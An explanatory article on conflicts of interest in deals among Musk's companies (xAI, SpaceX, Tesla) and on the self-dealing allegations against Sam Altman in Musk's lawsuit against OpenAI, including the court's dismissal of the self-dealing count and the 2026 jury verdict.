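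The approvals on xAI's side offered little protection. The merger agreement says xAI's "sole director" approved the sale but doesn't give a name. The director was almost certainly Musk, since Tesla's annual filing puts him on xAI's board. He also signed for xAI as its president. SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously, and its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, signed for the company. Musk and SpaceX's president had set Johnsen's salary. Each company had its own law firm (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*), but lawyers take instructions from the people running their client.

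At least one SpaceX director also had business with xAI. Antonio Gracias runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI. The leases commit xAI to pay Valor about $20.2 billion over their full terms, and xAI paid $885 million under them in 2025, so Valor had a reason to want a stronger company to own xAI. But funds connected with Gracias also held about 7% of SpaceX's Class A shares in May 2026, and they stood to lose if SpaceX overpaid for xAI.

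Shareholders also had to approve the deal. SpaceX needed a majority of its votes, while xAI needed a majority of all its votes and a separate majority among holders of its preferred shares. Tesla had given shareholders other than Musk their own vote on the SolarCity deal, but neither SpaceX nor xAI did so. The preferred vote may have given outside investors a veto, depending on how many of those shares Musk held. Under the agreement, xAI shareholders who object also have dissenters' rights, which let them seek the fair value of their shares in cash but not stop a sale.

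Tesla gained from the change, at least on paper. Its right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares, and it completed the purchase on 12 March, after government clearance, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The stake was less than 1% of SpaceX. At the $135 a share SpaceX expected from its June stock market listing, it was worth about $2.56 billion, 28% more than Tesla had paid.

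### The merger that two committees did not agree to

In October 2026 Musk confirmed that Tesla and SpaceX were discussing a merger. He said he liked the idea but warned investors not to treat it as settled. Special committees at the two companies, with five directors in all, handled the terms, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). Musk could not take part directly because of his conflict of interest.

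Both companies now had market prices. On the last trading day before the talks ended, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. A merger at those values would have given Tesla's shareholders 47.5% of the combined company. If those values were right and the committees had priced Tesla 10% lower, its shareholders would have lost about $89 billion.

In the last week of talks, Denholm said the boards were "making good progress". On 7 December both companies announced that the talks were over. Tesla said the committees could not agree on terms, including valuation, and SpaceX said they had failed to agree on "price and other terms", according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Both committees then dissolved.

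The committee's refusal of the merger is good evidence that directors at Musk's companies can turn down a deal he wants. He had pushed for the merger, and it would have strengthened his control. A committee that approved whatever he proposed would probably have agreed on a price.

The refusal to merge Tesla and SpaceX is weaker evidence that the committees were protecting outside shareholders. The companies' statements do not reveal which side refused or what it had been offered. Stumpf reports in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* that analysts thought Tesla's high valuation might have been part of the problem. If SpaceX's committee refused to overpay for Tesla, it also protected Musk's own money, since he owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. Refusing a deal that favoured SpaceX would have been stronger evidence, because it would have gone against his financial interest.

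Stumpf reported that Tesla's shares fell by nearly 12%, while TechSpot reported that SpaceX's rose 1.7% in early trading. These moves fit the idea that investors had expected good terms for Tesla. Tesla's shareholders may have lost a deal they would have liked, although the fall could also reflect disappointment about Tesla's prospects as a separate company. An independent committee can still misjudge a price, even though its independence removes one reason for a bad decision.

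The identities of the five directors also matter, but TechSpot did not name them. Ira Ehrenpreis, a Tesla director since 2007, also sat on SpaceX's board by June 2026. He held SpaceX shares worth about $185 million at the expected listing price. Tesla and SpaceX both class him as independent, but he would have been a poor choice to negotiate for either company against the other.

Tesla and SpaceX still have to negotiate over two joint projects, a planned chip factory called Terafab and Macrohard, AI software meant to do office and programming work. As of May 2026, they had not settled the financial terms or who would own the resulting technology, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). SpaceX's charter gives up certain corporate opportunities that come to Musk and lets him own businesses that compete with it. This would make it hard for SpaceX's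 shareholders to bring the kind of claim that Tesla's shareholders have made over xAI.

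## What self-dealing did Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI allege, and what became of it?

While Tesla's shareholders were accusing Musk of favouring his private companies, he was accusing Sam Altman of steering OpenAI into deals with companies in which Altman owned shares. A judge dismissed that claim in March 2025 because Musk had no right to bring it. The jury that heard the rest of his case in 2026 decided only that he had sued too late. But the trial also brought out facts about Altman's investments, some of which support Musk's allegation.

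Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Musk left its board in February 2018 but kept donating until September 2020. Estimates of his total donations range from $38 million to $45 million. Altman became chief executive in early 2019, and OpenAI launched a for-profit arm that March. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. On 14 November his lawyers filed a longer version, Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, as plaintiffs. It contained 26 counts, and count 23 alleged self-dealing.

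### The law on charity directors

Count 23 relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers directors who do business with their own charity. A deal counts as self-dealing if the charity is a party to it, a director has a material financial interest in it, and none of three exceptions applies. The first exception is for deals that the state's attorney general or a court has approved. Another lets a committee approve a deal when the full board can't act in time, if the board later ratifies it.

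The remaining exception, approval by the board beforehand, is the one most relevant to Altman. The directors must know about their colleague's interest and approve the deal in good faith without counting that colleague's vote. The deal must be for the charity's benefit and fair to it. The board must also have investigated alternatives and concluded that it could not reasonably get better terms. In the SolarCity case, a fair price made up for a poor process, but a charity's board must meet all these conditions to use the exception.

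Section 5233 therefore lets a director profit from a deal with the charity if the other directors do their job. It also strictly limits who can sue. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the attorney general can sue, but the charity, its members, directors and officers, and any "relator" (someone the attorney general has authorised to sue) can do so only if the attorney general is part of the case.

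The requirement that the charity be a party could have weakened Musk's claim even if the court had let him sue. His lawyers used the name "OpenAI" for both the charity and its for-profit companies, and section 5233 might not apply to a contract signed by one of those companies. The lawyers asked the court to disregard the separation between the companies, but the court never had to decide whether to do so for count 23.

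### The alleged conflicts

In part of count 23, the plaintiffs alleged that Altman and Brockman had set up OpenAI's for-profit companies to make money from the charity's technology and staff. The rest of the count concerned particular deals and investments. The plaintiffs made nearly all of these allegations "on information and belief", as Tesla's shareholders did with their claim about data.

Better evidence came on 12 May 2026, when Musk's trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

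| Company | What the plaintiffs alleged in 2024 | Altman's holding, as shown at trial |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Altman controlled it and could profit from its link to OpenAI | Not listed |
| Reddit | He owned 7.6% when OpenAI paid to license its content | Sold by the end of 2025 |
| Rain AI | OpenAI signed a $51 million chip deal in 2019, when he had a significant stake | Not listed |
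| Stripe | He and Brockman had stakes when OpenAI chose it to process payments | $633 million |
| Helion Energy | OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from it, and he had a "massive" stake | $1.7 billion |
| Humane | He owned 15% of this device maker, which planned to use OpenAI's software | Listed, but Reuters gave no value |
| Limitless | He had invested in a second device maker with the same plan | Not listed |
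| Jony Ive's device company | He and Ive, Apple's former design chief, planned it to exploit OpenAI's technology | Not listed |

The list confirms that Altman had invested in four of the seven outside companies. It doesn't disprove the other three allegations, because he could have sold a stake earlier, or OpenAI might never have completed a deal. The allegation about the Startup Fund was out of date, since Altman had given up control of it by March 2024, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission filing. The plaintiffs had missed five companies on the list, including Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company in which Altman's stake was worth $258 million.

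Musk's lawyers had also alleged that Altman secretly owned part of OpenAI's for-profit arm. Reuters reported that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, which answers that accusation but makes his conflict of interest in the outside deals worse. If OpenAI overpays a supplier in which he has a stake, he loses almost nothing as an owner of OpenAI and gains as an owner of the supplier. He owned about a third of Helion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so he would gain roughly 33 cents from each dollar OpenAI overpaid it. By the same arithmetic, Musk would gain 22 to 29 cents from each dollar that moved from Tesla to SpaceX.

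### Reddit, Helion and Stripe

OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to pay Reddit for content to train ChatGPT. Reddit's shares rose 10% after the announcement, which the plaintiffs said added $69 million to the value of Altman's stake. That would mean the stake was worth about $690 million beforehand, which is consistent with the "more than $600 million" that Reuters reported, based on filings, for the day Reddit went public.

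GeekWire put the deal at $200 million. Even if Reddit had given nothing in return, Altman's 7.6% share of that money would have been only about $15 million. Most of his gain must have come from investors valuing Reddit's data more highly. Checking whether OpenAI paid a fair price would therefore not have shown how much he stood to gain.

The plaintiffs pointed out that OpenAI had made no deal like Reddit's with The New York Times or the Chicago Tribune, two newspapers that were suing it and in which Altman had no stake. This comparison is weak because OpenAI had also licensed articles from publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Altman had a stake in either. Altman testified that the Reddit deal had come out of mediation under the threat of a lawsuit.

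Altman's part in the talks is harder to defend. Molo told him he had an "obvious conflict" in leading them. Altman replied that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". It was at most a partial recusal, because he stayed out of the final approval but not the bargaining. OpenAI may still have been treated fairly if the board knew about his stake and really examined the terms.

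Helion, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant, raises a bigger concern because it has no revenue, so its price depends heavily on what investors believe about it. Altman first invested in 2015 and put in $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it as a good deal. Helion agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with future energy. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement.

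Even if that is true, he had already recommended the company to the directors who then had to judge it. He also stayed on Helion's board until March 2026, when the two companies were discussing a larger deal.

According to press reports quoted in the House Oversight Committee's letter, Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. The deal could have raised the value of his stake on paper from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion. The reports describe only a proposal. Some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat about it because they feared their comments might end up in court. Recusal works poorly if the staff who assess a deal already know what their chief executive wants.

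The Stripe allegation is less worrying. Stripe handles payments for many companies, so OpenAI could compare its fees with those of competitors. But two of OpenAI's directors, Altman and Brockman, had stakes in Stripe. Brockman also disclosed around the time of the trial that he had stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. So as a board member, he would have been a poor judge of Altman's other deals.

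Altman testified that he fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. Some of the directors who removed him in 2023 had complained that they could not assess his conflicts. Both accounts could be partly true, since the Reddit and Helion agreements came after those directors had left. Board minutes would help settle the question, but the press accounts of the trial don't quote any that record who approved these deals or what the approvers knew.

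### Why the judge dismissed count 23

Before the trial, the plaintiffs asked for a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from doing business with "any entity in which any Defendant has a material financial interest". Because Microsoft was also a defendant and owned a large part of OpenAI's for-profit arm, the order, taken literally, might have stopped the charity from dealing with its own subsidiary.

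Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the request on 4 March 2025 and dismissed count 23. Musk and Zilis were not directors or officers of OpenAI, and the attorney general had not made them relators. They argued that they qualified as members because they had once sat on the board, but she held that past membership was not enough. As Fortune (2025) explained, they had no legal standing to make the complaint, so she didn't have to consider whether Altman had done anything wrong.

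Even if the court had accepted that Musk and Zilis had been members, their theory would not have covered the most important deals, because it applied only to transactions that took place at least partly during their membership. Musk left in 2018 and Zilis in March 2023, about a week after the latest date the plaintiffs gave for the Stripe deal. OpenAI made its agreements with Reddit and Helion in 2024.

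Musk and Zilis could also have sued as relators, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused their request for that status in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 1 May, Judge Gonzalez Rogers confirmed the dismissal and threw out two related claims for the same reason.

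Three weeks later, Musk's lawyers filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025). It left out Zilis and count 23 but kept the accusation of "rampant self-dealing" as background to the other claims. In a footnote, the lawyers argued that they did not need to repeat the dismissed claims to preserve them for appeal.

Limiting who can sue a charity makes sense, because former insiders and competitors could otherwise keep it in court for years. But a charity has no shareholders who could sue instead, so if its board is weak and the attorney general does not act, no one may examine a deal that involves a conflict of interest.

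### A trial about something else

The claims that reached trial were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI remain a charity. To prove unjust enrichment, he had to show that the defendants had unfairly kept the benefits. The jury heard about Altman's outside investments as evidence of his motives and honesty, but had no separate claim about them to decide.

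Musk had some evidence for his main claim. In 2017 Brockman wrote privately about the promise to stay a non-profit that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) The judge cited the note when she sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's emails with OpenAI's founders had created a trust. Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He was seeking up to $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion, completed in October 2025.

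On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it the same day. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not decide the allegations.

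Musk called this a "calendar technicality". He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but filing deadlines exist because memories fade and people build businesses on arrangements that nobody has challenged. His own complaint also contains evidence against him on timing. In March 2019, Altman sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit company, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

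The verdict has much less bearing on Altman's outside deals. OpenAI signed its deal with Reddit only three months before Musk sued, so he was almost certainly not too late to complain about it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. In an appeal, he could also try to revive count 23, but he would first have to persuade the court that a former director can sue under section 5233.

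### OpenAI's answer, and the charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI denied that Musk's donations had come with conditions and said it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. It also said that Musk had supported a for-profit conversion and wanted control of the company. Altman told the jury that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity" and attributed Musk's hostility partly to jealousy, according to Newsday.

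OpenAI's main argument about Musk's motive was that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. There is good evidence for this. xAI was a plaintiff and complained that OpenAI had discouraged investors from funding it. In February 2025, a week after Musk asked the judge to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets, he and a group of buyers offered $97.4 billion for all of them. His lawyers called the offer irrelevant. The judge didn't need the offer to reach her decision, but she said it undermined the claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

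Musk's claims can be right even though he competes with OpenAI. Altman's stakes in Helion and Reddit were real, and someone without Musk's money and grudge might not have paid for years of litigation to get them into evidence. His motive is still a reason to check his claims carefully and to be wary of the court orders he sought, especially one that would have restricted a competitor's choice of suppliers.

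Even if Musk is a hypocrite because his own companies deal with each other, his allegations about Altman could still be true. Under the "unclean hands" doctrine, a judge can refuse certain remedies to a plaintiff who behaved wrongly in the same matter. OpenAI raised this defence over Musk hiring away its staff, not over his dealings between Tesla and xAI, and the jury never reached it.

Hypocrisy is more relevant to whether Musk believes in the rule he proposed. A similar order against Tesla would have stopped it from selling batteries to xAI or investing $2 billion in that company, and Musk has not accepted any such limit for himself. He could answer that OpenAI began as a charity, and that the law is stricter with charities because they have no owners to protect their own interests. That distinction is fair and might justify a tougher rule for OpenAI than for Tesla, but it doesn't justify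 having no effective check at Tesla.

### Inquiries and rules since then

In a letter dated 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee gave Altman two weeks to provide every OpenAI conflict-of-interest policy since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews conflicts among the company's leaders. OpenAI's board created the audit committee after Altman returned in late 2023, and the company announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, two months before the Reddit deal. But according to the letter, OpenAI had disclosed no details of how the audit committee worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangements changed how Altman took part in that deal.

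Four days after the letter, ten Republican state attorneys general (early reports counted six) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to vet OpenAI's filings before the company sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" because the pooled funds they invest in would have to hold OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The commission declined to comment.

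By the end of June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*). A confidential filing goes to the regulator first, and the company must publish it before selling shares. The published version must describe related-party transactions above $120,000, the same threshold Tesla uses. Investors could then see the size of any such deals and Altman's interest in them. Musk's lawyers had to base most of their allegations about these on press reports.
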